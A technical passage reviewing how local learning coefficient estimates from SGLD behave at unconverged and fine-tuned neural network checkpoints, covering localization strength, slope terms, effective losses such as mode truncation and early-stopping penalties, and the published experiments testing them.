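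Unlike λ, this count also depends on how the model's weights are scaled. At b = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.09. If one rescales the weights so that the same change in the model's predictions takes a tenth of the distance, the curvature becomes 100 and the contribution 0.48. Furman and Lau report that rescaling ReLU units does not change the estimate, but they say this requires proper preconditioning, meaning step sizes that differ between weights. The problem is smaller when comparing a pretrained model with its fully fine-tuned version, since the two have the same set of weights and differ little in scale.

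With a very strong penalty, the estimate approaches

(b/γ)·(½·tr H − b‖g‖²),

where tr H is the sum of all the curvatures. At a minimum the gradient vanishes and only the sum of the curvatures is left. That is an older measure of flatness. Lau and colleagues discuss it as the result of averaging the loss over Gaussian noise around w*, and they object that the posterior of a singular model is not Gaussian. An extreme γ makes the localized posterior Gaussian regardless of the loss, and so turns the LLC estimate back into the measure it was meant to improve on.

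### Published settings

When a chain diverges or falls into a region of lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend a small γ, from 1 to 10, with a smaller step size and a longer chain. They used γ = 1 for their deep linear networks and ResNet18 image classifiers, and up to 100 for a language model.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used much stronger penalties. It tracked the LLC throughout the training of small transformers, including at many checkpoints nowhere near a minimum. For a one-layer language model, it set γ = 300. For a two-layer model with about 3 million weights, the appendix text gives γ = 100, and the table beside it gives 200. The table labels that row εγ/2, where ε is the SGLD step size, but the label cannot be right, because each step would then overshoot the checkpoint about 200-fold.

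They also replaced the default b = n/log n with m/log m, where m is the SGLD batch size. With m = 100 this gives b = 21.7. They made this change for numerical reasons unrelated to slopes. As n grows, the default b multiplies the gradient by a larger number, so the step size has to shrink to keep the chain stable. The noise then becomes too weak relative to the gradient, and the chain needs larger batches and more steps. They advise keeping β as large as possible up to 1/log n, and γ as small as possible without letting the chain escape to better optima.

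The two groups' settings differ less than their values of γ suggest, because a short chain also limits how far the samples spread. If we ignore batch noise, T steps of size ε give the samples a variance of about εT in a flat direction, which is the variance a penalty of strength 1/(εT) would give. The ResNet18 chains had 3,000 steps of size 2·10⁻⁷, so their length acted like a penalty of about 1,700, and the nominal γ = 1 had almost no effect. In the table, the approximate curvature above which a direction counts is the larger of γ and 1/(εT), divided by b.

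| Experiment | b | γ | 1/(εT) | Curvature threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks with 100 million weights | 72,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.014 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 4,600 | 1 | 1,700 | 0.36 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, one-layer language model | 21.7 | 300 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 or 200 | 5 | 4.6 or 9.2 |
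| Hoogland and colleagues, transformer for linear regression | 67 | 67 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

The spread of the samples can be compared between rows, but the thresholds can't, because the losses have different units. In flat directions, the samples had a standard deviation of up to 0.1 per weight around the two-layer language model, but only about 0.024 around the ResNet18. The ResNet18 samples therefore stayed closer to the checkpoint, even though that experiment used a weaker penalty.

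### Testing samplers where the answer is known

Whether SGLD samples the localized posterior correctly is a separate problem from the slope. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, review the convergence proofs for SGLD and find little that applies to neural networks. The existing guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved in 2011 that, without mini-batches, the algorithm diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

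The loss u⁴ shows why. Without noise, one step multiplies u by 1 − 2εbu². Once u² exceeds 1/(εb), the step overshoots zero and lands further from it than before, and every later step overshoots by more. For b = 690 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this happens beyond u = 12. A chain that runs forever will eventually reach that region by chance. The quadratic penalty cannot prevent this, because its gradient grows only linearly.

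Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the squared-error loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. The standard guarantees therefore fail for every such network with more than one layer. Researchers still obtain good local estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland consider explaining why an open theoretical problem. They think a central part of that problem is what determines the region a chain effectively explores, since the Gaussian penalty sets no boundary.

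Because they had no guarantee, Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from deep linear networks, for which they can compute the exact LLC. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the smallest LLC among all the best weights, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at the point they sampled. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead generate points whose own LLC they know. Some of these points are maximally degenerate, in networks of up to 100 million weights. Others are less degenerate, but finding their true LLC takes so much computation that these networks have at most about 10,000 weights.

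They tested five samplers with γ = 1, β = 1/log n, a million examples and 50,000 steps, and discarded the first 90% of the steps. The best samplers on the large networks were two variants of SGLD that adapt each weight's step size to its recent gradients, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do. Both stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD and more often ranked two networks correctly. Plain SGLD came close to the right average only at step sizes where many of its chains also diverged.

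On the small networks, two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, performed best overall. Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate points but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam variants overestimated it at the less degenerate points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. A sampler's error can therefore depend on the degeneracy it is used to measure.

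They recommend the RMSProp variant partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, it produces enormous values or none at all, whereas plain SGLD can produce a plausible but wrong number. They saw the same difference when estimating the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer language model, although no true value exists there to compare against.

The benchmark is limited for fine-tuned models because every test point is an exact minimum. It measures how well a sampler reproduces the localized posterior, but at an unfinished checkpoint the exact localized posterior contains the slope term, so even a perfect sampler would give −0.59 for the direction with a = 10 and g = 1 at b = 21.7 and γ = 1. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of independent constraints on the weights near the point, while in other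 models it can be lower, as with u⁴.

### Whether tight settings make every checkpoint look stable

Hoogland and colleagues know that the LLC is defined only at minima. They call it surprising that the estimator works far from a minimum, since the chains might be expected to move in directions that lower the loss. They report stable estimates throughout training "with sufficient localization", which gives reason to suspect that the localization alone produces the stability.

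The formula supports part of this suspicion. If a checkpoint has a complexity term of 100 and a gradient of length 1 that lies entirely in flat directions, the gradient lowers the estimate to −371 at b = 21.7 and γ = 1, an obvious drop. At γ = 300, it lowers the estimate only to 98.4, assuming the complexity term is still 100. A researcher who uses the strong penalty cannot tell from the estimate alone that this checkpoint is not a minimum.

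A short chain also hides the slope, but it does so by shrinking each direction's contribution towards zero. Under a weak penalty and with small steps, the estimate from a single direction after T steps is the estimate a long chain would reach, multiplied by 1 − exp(−εbaT). Both terms of the estimate grow together, so stopping early never changes the contribution's sign. If εbaT is 0.1, a direction that should give −0.59 gives −0.06. In a whole network, stopping early leaves out the flatter directions, which in an unfinished fine-tuning run are the ones where the optimizer has made the least progress.

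Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow upward trend can mean a serious underestimate. A flat loss trace is a good test of whether the chain has reached equilibrium, but it does not show that the checkpoint was at a minimum. A chain that has slid from a sloping checkpoint to the bottom of a parabola also has a flat trace. The only sign of the slope is that the trace levels off lower than it would have at a minimum, and the researcher does not know what that higher level would be.

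Some of the smoothness in published curves also comes from reusing the random seed. Hoogland and colleagues reset the seed before each estimate, so every checkpoint receives the same noise and the same order of batches. They checked that this leaves the overall shape of the curve unchanged, but it removes differences between neighbouring checkpoints that would otherwise show how noisy the estimates are.

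Tightly localized estimates still contain some information. In Hoogland and colleagues' experiments, the estimates rose, fell and levelled off during training, and most of the stages between the plateaus coincided with changes in what the transformers had learned. In the linear regression transformer, the LLC estimates also showed clear stage boundaries that simpler curvature measures, based on second derivatives, did not. This is evidence that the estimator responds to something real in the network at γ/b = 1. It is weaker evidence that the estimator responds to degeneracy, because a change in the slope term or in the number of steep directions could also change the estimates.

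Fine-tuning is a harder case than training from scratch because the weights move so little. In the constructed run, Adam can change each weight by at most about 0.00375. With γ = 100, the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1 in flat directions, about 27 times as far. The sampler therefore averages over distances much larger than the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Keeping the samples within 0.00375 of the checkpoint would require γ ≈ 71,000. At b = 21.7, the estimate would then count only directions with curvature above about 3,300.

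## Other losses for which an unfinished checkpoint is a minimum

Hoogland and colleagues found that their LLC estimates stayed stable at checkpoints far from a minimum. They suggest that such a checkpoint may be a critical point (a point with zero gradient) of some loss other than the training loss, and that the estimator may in effect return the LLC of that loss. They compare this to Waddington's ideas about development and speak of a "stably evolving equilibrium", but they don't identify the loss and leave the question to future work. If such a loss exists for a fine-tuned checkpoint, the estimate may be meaningful even if the training loss has a slope there.

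### Any point is a minimum of some loss

Any checkpoint w* is the minimum of some loss, such as the squared distance ‖w − w*‖². But the LLC of that loss is d/2 for every checkpoint of a model with d weights, so it gives no information about the checkpoint. A less artificial choice is L(w) − g·(w − w*), where g is the gradient of L at w*. Subtracting the slope in this way leaves the curvature unchanged, so w* is a minimum if L curves upwards in every direction there. An estimate on this loss would consist of the complexity term alone, but the usual estimator samples from L, so its result still contains the slope term.

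Another option is to replace the labels in the dataset with the checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues do. Every checkpoint is then an exact minimum of its own loss, because no prediction fits a distribution better than the distribution itself. The LLC of this loss is well defined and can differ between checkpoints. It measures how freely the weights can vary without changing the predictions, whether or not they fit the fine-tuning data.

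An effective loss can therefore support a claim about fine-tuning only if a researcher can specify it without looking at the checkpoint, for example from the data or the training settings. The checkpoint must also lie near a minimum of that loss, and the estimator must return the effective loss's LLC even though it samples from the training loss. Hoogland and colleagues do not set these requirements, but their suggestion must meet them to support such a claim.

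### Keeping only the patterns the model has learned

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives the most developed proposal. Its effective loss is the expected loss on a simplified version of the data.

For contexts x and continuations y of fixed lengths, the probabilities q(y|x) form a matrix with a column for each context and a row for each continuation. Multiplying each column by √q(x) makes frequent contexts count for more. A singular value decomposition splits the weighted matrix into a sum of simple patterns, which Chen and Murfet call modes. Each mode pairs a weighted set of contexts with a weighted set of continuations, and its singular value gives its strength.

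For example, if y always follows x and never follows anything else, the pair forms its own mode with singular value √q(x). The singular value is 0.1 if the context x has a frequency of 1%, and 0.01 if it has a frequency of 1 in 10,000. In the Pile, a large collection of text, Chen and Murfet found a mode that links the contexts "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Other modes involve closing brackets and line breaks.

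To simplify the data, they sort the modes by strength and keep those above a cutoff. Deleting the weak modes can make some probabilities negative, so they consider only genuine probability distributions built from the remaining modes and choose the one closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The truncated loss is the expected loss on this distribution. If the cutoff keeps the modes that the model has learned, they consider it more plausible that a checkpoint is a local minimum of the truncated loss than of the full loss, but they "do not completely resolve this point".

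Their main theorem concerns the estimator. It assumes two things about the region that the SGLD chains visit:

- The gradients of the full and the truncated loss differ by less than A in length. Chen and Murfet sum this up as "can't learn", because the omitted patterns hardly pull on the weights.
- The two losses themselves differ by less than B.

The proof compares two chains that start at the same weights and receive the same noise, one for each loss. At every step of size ε, the difference between the gradients can push the chains apart by at most εbA/2, while the localizing penalty pulls them back together. Let M be a limit on how fast the gradient changes from place to place, which is in effect the largest curvature. If γ is larger than bM and the steps are small enough, the chains never get further apart than A/(γ/b − M). With Q as the steepest slope of the loss in the region, the two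 LLC estimates then differ by at most

bQA/(γ/b − M) + 2bB,

apart from a sampling error that becomes negligible for large datasets and batches. Chen and Murfet call the need for large batches a weakness, since SGLD normally uses small ones.

They check the conditions against settings used for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. With b = 10 and γ = 300, the theorem requires M to be below 30. Halving b and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120. They found no measurements of the curvature of large transformers, but the largest curvature in a trained image network with 270,000 weights was about 150. They take Q to be below 10, based on gradient sizes reported for the training of large language models. If M is 20 and Q is 10, the bound is 10A + 20B.

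### What agreement between the two estimates is worth

The theorem shows that two estimates are close to each other, but not that either is close to an LLC. Under the condition γ > bM, the penalty outweighs the curvature in every direction, so a quadratic direction adds less than ¼ to the estimate, although it adds ½ to λ. The theorem therefore applies only at settings where the estimate for an ordinary quadratic minimum is less than half of the true LLC.

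The earlier two-layer linear network illustrates this at the saddle where it has learned the component of strength 5 but has not begun to learn the one of strength 1. Let u and v be the weights whose product is the learned part of the second component. The full loss is then (1 − uv)²/2, which has a saddle at u = v = 0 with curvatures of 1 and −1. If the cutoff removes the second component, the truncated loss is u²v²/2, and the same point is a minimum with λ = 1/2.

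With γ = 1,000 and b = 10, the estimates on the two losses agree, but both are within 0.001 of zero, far from 1/2. With b = 690, the estimate is −0.91 on the full loss and still about zero on the truncated one, so the estimator now responds to the component that the network has not learned. This fits Chen and Murfet's description of the inverse temperature as a dial for resolution, where weaker patterns affect the estimate at a higher b.

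The theorem also can't rule out a slope term. If the checkpoint is a minimum of the truncated loss, the truncated gradient there is zero, so the first condition requires the full gradient g to be shorter than A. It can't be longer than Q either. The first part of the bound is then at least b²‖g‖²/(γ − bM), which exceeds b²‖g‖²/γ, the largest slope term possible when no direction curves downwards. The theorem therefore always allows the two estimates to differ by at least the whole slope term. Chen and Murfet don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their bound. Truncation makes the estimate trustworthy only when the gradient is small enough for the slope term not to matter.

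### A pattern the model is still learning

The "can't learn" condition is plausible for patterns that a model lacks the capacity to learn, or that are too fine for it to learn yet. Chen and Murfet argue, following Rogers and McClelland's work on how networks learn categories, that a model has little gradient for fine distinctions before it has learned the coarse ones. The incidental details of individual answers may still be too fine to learn after 375 steps of the constructed run.

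It doesn't describe the pattern that the developer wants to teach, which occurs in most of the examples and probably supplies much of the gradient while the model is learning it. If the cutoff removes the pattern, the two gradients differ substantially and A is large. If the cutoff keeps the pattern, the truncated data contain it at full strength, so a model that has learned only half of it is not at a minimum of the truncated loss.

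In the earlier example, a single weight u gives a fixed refusal the probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and starts at 0, where the model refuses half of the requests. At u = 1 the model refuses 73% of the time, and the gradient of the loss is −0.27. If truncation removes the new pattern and leaves refusals in half of the answers, the minimum is at u = 0, and the gradient at u = 1 is +0.23. The two gradients differ by 0.5 at every u, so A must be at least 0.5. Data with 73% refusals would put the minimum at u = 1, but the 73% figure comes only from the checkpoint itself.

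The second condition may also be harder to meet on fine-tuning data. Chen and Murfet's plausibility argument for it requires that the probability of a particular text fall quickly as the text gets longer. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and an entropy rate (the average new information per token) of one bit per token, their formula requires contexts of more than 33 tokens for next-token prediction. The entropy rate could be much lower if a language model generated the examples from a few templates. At 0.1 bits per token, the formula requires contexts of about 340 tokens.

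If the effective loss contains whatever a model has learned, the pretrained and fine-tuned models have different effective losses, so a difference between their LLC estimates could come from the weights or from the change of loss. Using the same cutoff for both models would avoid this, but then at least one of them may not be at a minimum.

### A different loss with the same minima

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give a different justification for estimating with a loss other than the training loss. They trained reinforcement learning agents to reach a goal on a grid. The loss they estimate with is the regret, the amount by which an agent's expected return falls short of the best possible. It depends on a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less, and on a mixing parameter, which sets how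 often the goal is at a random place instead of in the corner.

The optimal policies are the same for any values of the two numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Elliott and colleagues say this is also true of the policies at the intermediate plateaus of training. They conclude that it makes sense to estimate an agent's LLC using values other than those it was trained on, and to compare differently trained agents on one fixed regret function.

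This argument is not circular, because the experimenter chooses the regret function in advance and the claim about shared minima does not refer to any checkpoint. But it only shows that a minimum of one loss is also a minimum of the other, so it doesn't help with a point that is a minimum of neither. The remark also does not prove that the policies at the intermediate plateaus are local minima of the regret.

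A fine-tuning run can meet the condition if it trains on a mixture of two datasets, with loss (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, and the same weights minimize both L₁ and L₂. Those weights then minimize the mixture loss for every α. Changing α from one value strictly between 0 and 1 to another changes the excess loss near those weights by at most a constant factor, so λ also stays the same.

If the datasets conflict, the minimum of their mixed loss depends on α. Let L₁ = u² be the loss on general text and L₂ = (u − 1)² the loss on the new answers. The mixture (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂ then has its minimum at u = α. If a run on the new answers starts at 0 and stops at 0.3, it ends at the minimum of the mixture with α = 0.3, but we have again chosen α to match the checkpoint. In a model with many weights, generally no α works, because a single number can't place the minimum correctly in every direction.

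A replacement loss also needs checking. In their appendix, Elliott and colleagues warn against settings that cause the sampler to train the model and spend much of its time at a lower regret than the checkpoint's. On a replacement loss, spending that much time below the checkpoint's value would be as much of a warning sign as a negative estimate is on the training loss.

### Early stopping as a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

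The training settings suggest another effective loss, since stopping early acts much like a prior centred on the pretrained weights w₀. Gradient descent that stops after T steps at learning rate η ends near the minimum of

L(w) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2ηT),

the new loss plus a quadratic penalty of strength 1/(ηT). In a direction with curvature a, let s = ηaT. The run covers a fraction 1 − e^(−s) of the way from w₀ to the minimum of L, and the minimum of the penalized loss lies at a fraction s/(1 + s). For the constructed run, 1/(ηT) is about 267.

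| s = ηaT | Curvature a in the constructed run | Fraction covered by the run | Position of the penalized minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 267 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

When L is a squared error, the penalized problem is ridge regression. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that no penalty strength makes the two fractions equal in all directions. But when the strength is one over the training time, the expected squared error of the stopped run's coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, at every stopping time.

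They also give a penalty for which the match is exact. Its strength in a direction with curvature a is a/(e^s − 1), which in the constructed run is close to 267 in flat directions, 220 at a = 100 and 24 at a = 1,000. For a quadratic loss and gradient descent with small steps and no noise, the stopped run is exactly at the minimum of an effective loss that the researcher can specify from the data, the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of steps. Batch noise moves the run only slightly away from this minimum. In the direction with a = C = 100, a typical deviation of 0.0004 raises the effective loss by about 0.00003 nats, compared with a gap of 0.0024 nats on the training loss.

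Ali and colleagues start from zero, but other work starts from earlier weights. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends the equivalence with ridge regression to a sequence of linear regression tasks, each starting from the previous task's solution. For language models, *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that one can "roughly" view early stopping as a ridge regression problem.

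The approximation is looser for the losses that language models use. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for smooth convex losses, the ratio of the stopped and penalized solutions' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, two solutions of equal length are 77% of that length apart. In logistic regression with more weights than examples, the distance between the paths of stopped and penalized solutions goes to zero in a commonly studied case but can grow without limit in the worst case.

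In the refusal example, the approximation supplies a minimum but underestimates how far training moves u. The loss alone has no minimum. With ηT = 10, adding the penalty creates one at u = 1.63, while gradient descent from u = 0 with small steps reaches u = 2.18 in the same time.

The form of the penalty also depends on how the model uses its weights. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient of a linear model is a product of separate weights, somewhat as in a LoRA adapter. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that fine-tuning such a network amounts to applying a penalty called hyperbolic entropy. To leading order, this penalty does not push an irrelevant coefficient inherited from pretraining towards zero, as long as the coefficient keeps its sign. Adam complicates the penalty further because it rescales each weight's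 steps by an amount that changes during the run.

### The LLC of the early-stopping loss

The early-stopping loss has an uninformative LLC even where the approximation is good. The penalty that makes the checkpoint a minimum is positive in every direction, including those in which the weights can move without changing the predictions, so it also removes the degeneracy that the LLC is supposed to measure. In the quadratic model, the loss has a curvature of at least 267 everywhere in the constructed run, so the minimum is regular and λ = d/2. A LoRA adapter with 131,072 trainable weights would have λ = 65,536 whatever it had learned. This is an inference from the formulas, since Ali and colleagues do not discuss the LLC.

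The LLC estimator also has a quadratic penalty, but it is centred on the checkpoint, so its gradient there is zero. The early-stopping penalty is centred on the pretrained weights, which gives it a gradient at the checkpoint that cancels the gradient of the training loss. Because the estimator's penalty has no such effect, early stopping does not explain why the usual estimate should be free of a slope term.

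A researcher could centre the sampler's penalty on w₀ and set its strength to b/(ηT). The samples would then centre approximately on the checkpoint, and each direction would add about ½·s/(1 + s) to the estimate, half the fraction in the last column of the table above. With the exact penalty of Ali and colleagues, multiplied by b, each direction would add ½·(1 − e^(−s)), half the fraction of the distance to the minimum that the run covered. The next table gives the results for a direction with curvature 100 that started 0.01 from its minimum.

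| Penalty in the sampler | Estimate at b = 21.7 | Estimate at b = 690 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength b/(ηT), centred on the checkpoint | 0.11 | −0.63 |
| Strength b/(ηT), centred on the pretrained weights | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Exact penalty times b, centred on the pretrained weights | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The exact version removes the slope term at both temperatures. Summed over all directions, it gives half the number of directions that the run had time to learn, counting partly learned directions as fractions. This quantity is meaningful, but it depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and training the same model for longer would raise it even if the loss stayed the same. The strengths are also far outside the usual range. At b = 21.7, b/(ηT) is about 5,800, while published values of γ are between 1 and 300.

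The early-stopping loss is not circular in the way that ‖w − w*‖² is, because moving the checkpoint randomly generally takes it away from the minimum. But after a short run, a checkpoint easily passes the test of being a minimum. In plain SGD, the displacement w₀ − w* equals η times the sum of the batch gradients, so dividing it by ηT gives the average gradient over the run. The checkpoint is a critical point of the loss with the simple quadratic penalty exactly when its final gradient equals this average. Without batch noise, the final gradient is 95% of the average at s = 0.1, 58% at s = 1 and 16% at s = 3. The agreement is best in the flattest directions, but any smooth loss would produce it there, because the weights have barely moved and the gradient has barely changed.

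## What has been measured at unconverged and fine-tuned checkpoints

Truncated data and early stopping give only partial reasons to expect a meaningful LLC at an unfinished checkpoint, so the evidence for trusting such estimates comes mostly from experiments. An experiment can test an estimate's accuracy only if researchers know the true λ. If theory predicts only which of two networks has the larger λ, an experiment can test whether the estimates follow that order. Most published curves give weaker evidence, showing only that the estimate changed at about the same time as something else in the network.

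### Deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues tested the accuracy of their estimates on about 550 deep linear networks with between 1,000 and 100 million weights. They chose each network's depth, layer widths and weights at random, and gave about half of the weight matrices a random lower rank so that the networks differed in degeneracy. They made each network's dataset by using the network to label 100,000 or a million random inputs. The estimates were about as close to the theoretical values after 50,000 steps of SGD on this dataset as at the weights that produced the labels.

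The trained networks come closest to a real checkpoint, but their training was effectively much longer than a short fine-tuning run. Their learning rate was 0.01, and momentum of 0.9 raises the effective rate roughly tenfold. The effective learning rate times the number of steps is therefore about 5,000, compared with 0.00375 in the constructed run. With that much training, a direction with curvature 0.01 would keep a fraction e⁻⁵⁰ of its initial displacement. In the constructed run, only directions with curvature above 13,000 would shrink that much.

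The labels also contained no noise, so the true weights minimize the loss on every example, and therefore both the training loss and the population loss. Batch noise also vanishes at those weights, so SGD does not keep moving around the minimum. With real fine-tuning data, the training and population minima would differ and batch noise would persist.

Researchers cannot check an estimate at an unfinished checkpoint against the true λ, because the checkpoint has none. They could still compare it with the LLC of the minimum that training was approaching. In Cai's handwritten-digit networks the two clearly did not match, since the usual estimate averaged −3,161 after the first epoch and the LLC of a minimum cannot be negative.

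### Comparisons between trained networks

The true LLC values of ordinary networks are not known, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates with one another. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, using the same sampler settings within each set of comparisons. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Most of these runs reached a training loss of zero, so the slope of the loss is unlikely to explain the differences at the end of training. But no theorem gave the correct order beforehand, so the result is only a correlation between LLC estimates and accuracy.

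Lau and colleagues' comparison of two optimizers comes closer to testing whether LLC estimates rank networks in the right order. Entropy-SGD is designed to lower the local free energy instead of the loss alone, so it should find minima with a lower LLC than ordinary SGD does. They trained a network with 1.9 million weights on handwritten digits 80 times with each optimizer, until it misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 training images. The LLC estimates were all around 1,000, and those for entropy-SGD were lower, as expected.

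Another of their experiments shows how a network that has converged on one loss can have a slope on another. They trained the ResNet18 with a penalty α‖w‖² added to the loss, but ran the sampler on the loss without the penalty. Stronger penalties gave lower LLC estimates. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the unpenalized loss has gradient −2αw. For α = 0.01 and an invented weight vector length of 10, this gradient has length 0.2. Over one of their 2,000-step chains, moving down such a gradient would lower the estimate by about 40 if the curvature along it is well below 4. More degeneracy and a steeper slope could therefore both explain the lower estimates.

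Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of a small language model at the end of ten training runs with different random seeds. Each run took 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate and made one pass through its data. The estimates were very similar and were a small fraction of the model's 3.4 million weights. Their agreement shows that the measurement is reproducible for a transformer trained on text. It doesn't rule out a slope term, because runs with the same schedule would tend to stop at similar losses and with similar gradients.

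### Estimates during training

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough for them to compare LLC estimates with theory during training. The network compresses a few rarely active inputs through a narrow hidden layer and reconstructs them. As Lau and colleagues summarize the result, the training loss fell in steps while both the estimated and theoretical LLC rose in steps. This comparison can test the estimates' accuracy only on the plateaus, where the weights are near a critical point, because the theoretical values are for the critical points.

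A drop in the loss alongside a rise in the estimated LLC is weaker evidence when there are no theoretical values to compare with, because moving down within the same basin lowers the loss and can also raise the estimate by shrinking the slope term. A researcher therefore has to show that the slope was small on both plateaus before attributing the rise to a more complex solution.

Elliott and colleagues found the same pattern in their grid-world agents, where the estimated LLC stepped up as the regret stepped down. The transitions were still visible when they estimated the LLC only on situations where successive policies had the same regret, so a change in the height of the loss can't explain that result. If the regret on those situations was zero, the slope can't explain it either, because regret is never negative and zero is its minimum. If the regret was positive, the policies could still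 have had different gradients. The experiment tests whether the LLC detects a known change in behaviour. It also has some value as a test of whether the LLC ranks policies correctly, because the theory predicts that later policies are more complex.

Hoogland and colleagues' estimates of λ for small transformers both rose and fell during training. A fall is harder than a rise to explain by a checkpoint settling into its basin, although the slope term can also grow, lowering the estimate, when training reaches a steeper stretch of the loss. Nobody knows the true λ at any of these checkpoints, so their evidence, including the comparison with simpler curvature measures, can only show whether changes in the estimates coincide with other signs of development.

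Wang and colleagues made each estimate by letting only one attention head's weights vary. They trust the order of the estimates more than the values. Heads with similar roles had similar curves. All heads in one checkpoint share the same loss, which removes one source of error. But each head's slope term depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to that head's weights. A head that is still learning can have a larger slope term than one that has finished, so their estimates could be in the wrong order.

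None of these experiments used a pretrained language model and a new dataset.

### Scoring a pretrained model before fine-tuning

Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, avoid measuring anything at the end of fine-tuning. They score a pretrained checkpoint by how many nearby weights would do well on the new task. Let K₁(w) be the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the new task, and n₁ the number of fine-tuning examples. Their downstream free energy is

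−log ∫_B φ(w)·exp(−n₁K₁(w)) dw,

where B is a ball around the pretrained weights. Only the backbone (all layers below the final output layer) may vary in this ball. The integral exists whether or not the pretrained weights are a minimum of the new loss, so an unfinished fine-tuning run does not affect it.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, the loss on the new task has a curvature of 100, there are 6,000 examples, and the prior is uniform within 0.05 of the pretrained weight. If the best weight for the new task is 0.01 away from the pretrained weight, the downstream free energy is 3.4 nats. If it is 0.06 away, just outside the prior's range, the free energy rises to 36.4 nats, and 30 of those come from the loss that remains at the best weight within the range. A checkpoint therefore has low downstream free energy when good solutions are close to it and take up a lot of volume.

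With many examples, Munn and Wei approximate the downstream free energy by

n₁K₁(w₁) + λ₁ log n₁,

where w₁ is the best setting of the weights in the ball and λ₁ is its learning coefficient. This approximation brings back a condition on where the minimum lies. If the loss still slopes outwards at the best weights, they sit on the surface of the ball. The region of nearly optimal weights is then generally a thin cap, and its volume shrinks as ε^((d+1)/2), where d is the number of weights that may vary. The exponent is (d+1)/2 whatever the degeneracy of the model, because the round surface of the ball limits movement even in directions where the loss is flat. λ₁ measures the model's complexity only if the ball is large enough to contain a minimum of the new loss.

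Developers often don't know the downstream task during pretraining, so Munn and Wei use a proxy from the pretraining data. They prove that

K₁(w₁) + λ₁·(log n₁)/n₁ ≤ M·K₀(w*) + D + λ₀·(log n₁)/n₁,

where K₀ is the divergence on the pretraining distribution, λ₀ the learning coefficient there, and D a constant that does not depend on the checkpoint. M is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the new and the old distribution give to the same example. The proof assumes that the pretrained checkpoint is a local minimum of the pretraining test loss, that λ₁ is no larger than λ₀, and that M is finite.

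For text, M can be so large that the bound is useless. If each token of a 300-token answer is twice as likely in the fine-tuning data as in the pretraining data, the ratio for the whole answer is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Even a moderate M matters, because the proxy multiplies the pretraining loss by M. At M = 10, the earlier threshold of 0.145 nats for a λ difference of 100 shrinks to 0.0145 nats. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller free energy, so the proxy needs experimental support.

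Munn and Wei tested the proxy on image models. They pretrained ResNet18 classifiers on 64 classes of small photographs, gave each model a new output layer, and fine-tuned the model for 100 steps on 20 other classes, with a lower learning rate for the backbone than for the output layer. In a second test, they averaged accuracy over 100 tasks, each with only five classes and five training images per class. They estimated the proxy by computing a localized WBIC, which is the average total loss on the pretraining data for weights sampled around the checkpoint.

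They then calculated how strongly each of three measurements of the pretrained model correlated with accuracy after fine-tuning:

| Measured on the pretrained model | Correlation with accuracy on 20 classes | Correlation with accuracy on 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.820 | −0.890 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse | −0.632 | −0.188 |

Geometric complexity measures how strongly the network's output changes with its input, and neural collapse measures how tightly the last-layer features of each class cluster together. On the 20-class task, free energy accounts for slightly more of the variation in accuracy (67%) than geometric complexity does (59%). With 25 training images, free energy accounts for 79% and geometric complexity for 20%.

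These are the strongest published results linking an SLT quantity to short fine-tuning runs, but they don't validate an LLC measured at the end of such a run. Munn and Wei trained the models in this comparison to convergence before measuring them, and the measurement uses only the pretraining loss. WBIC also combines fit and complexity, although Munn and Wei report that the final pretraining losses were often similar. They varied the free energy by changing the learning rate, batch size and momentum, any of which could also improve fine-tuning in some other way.

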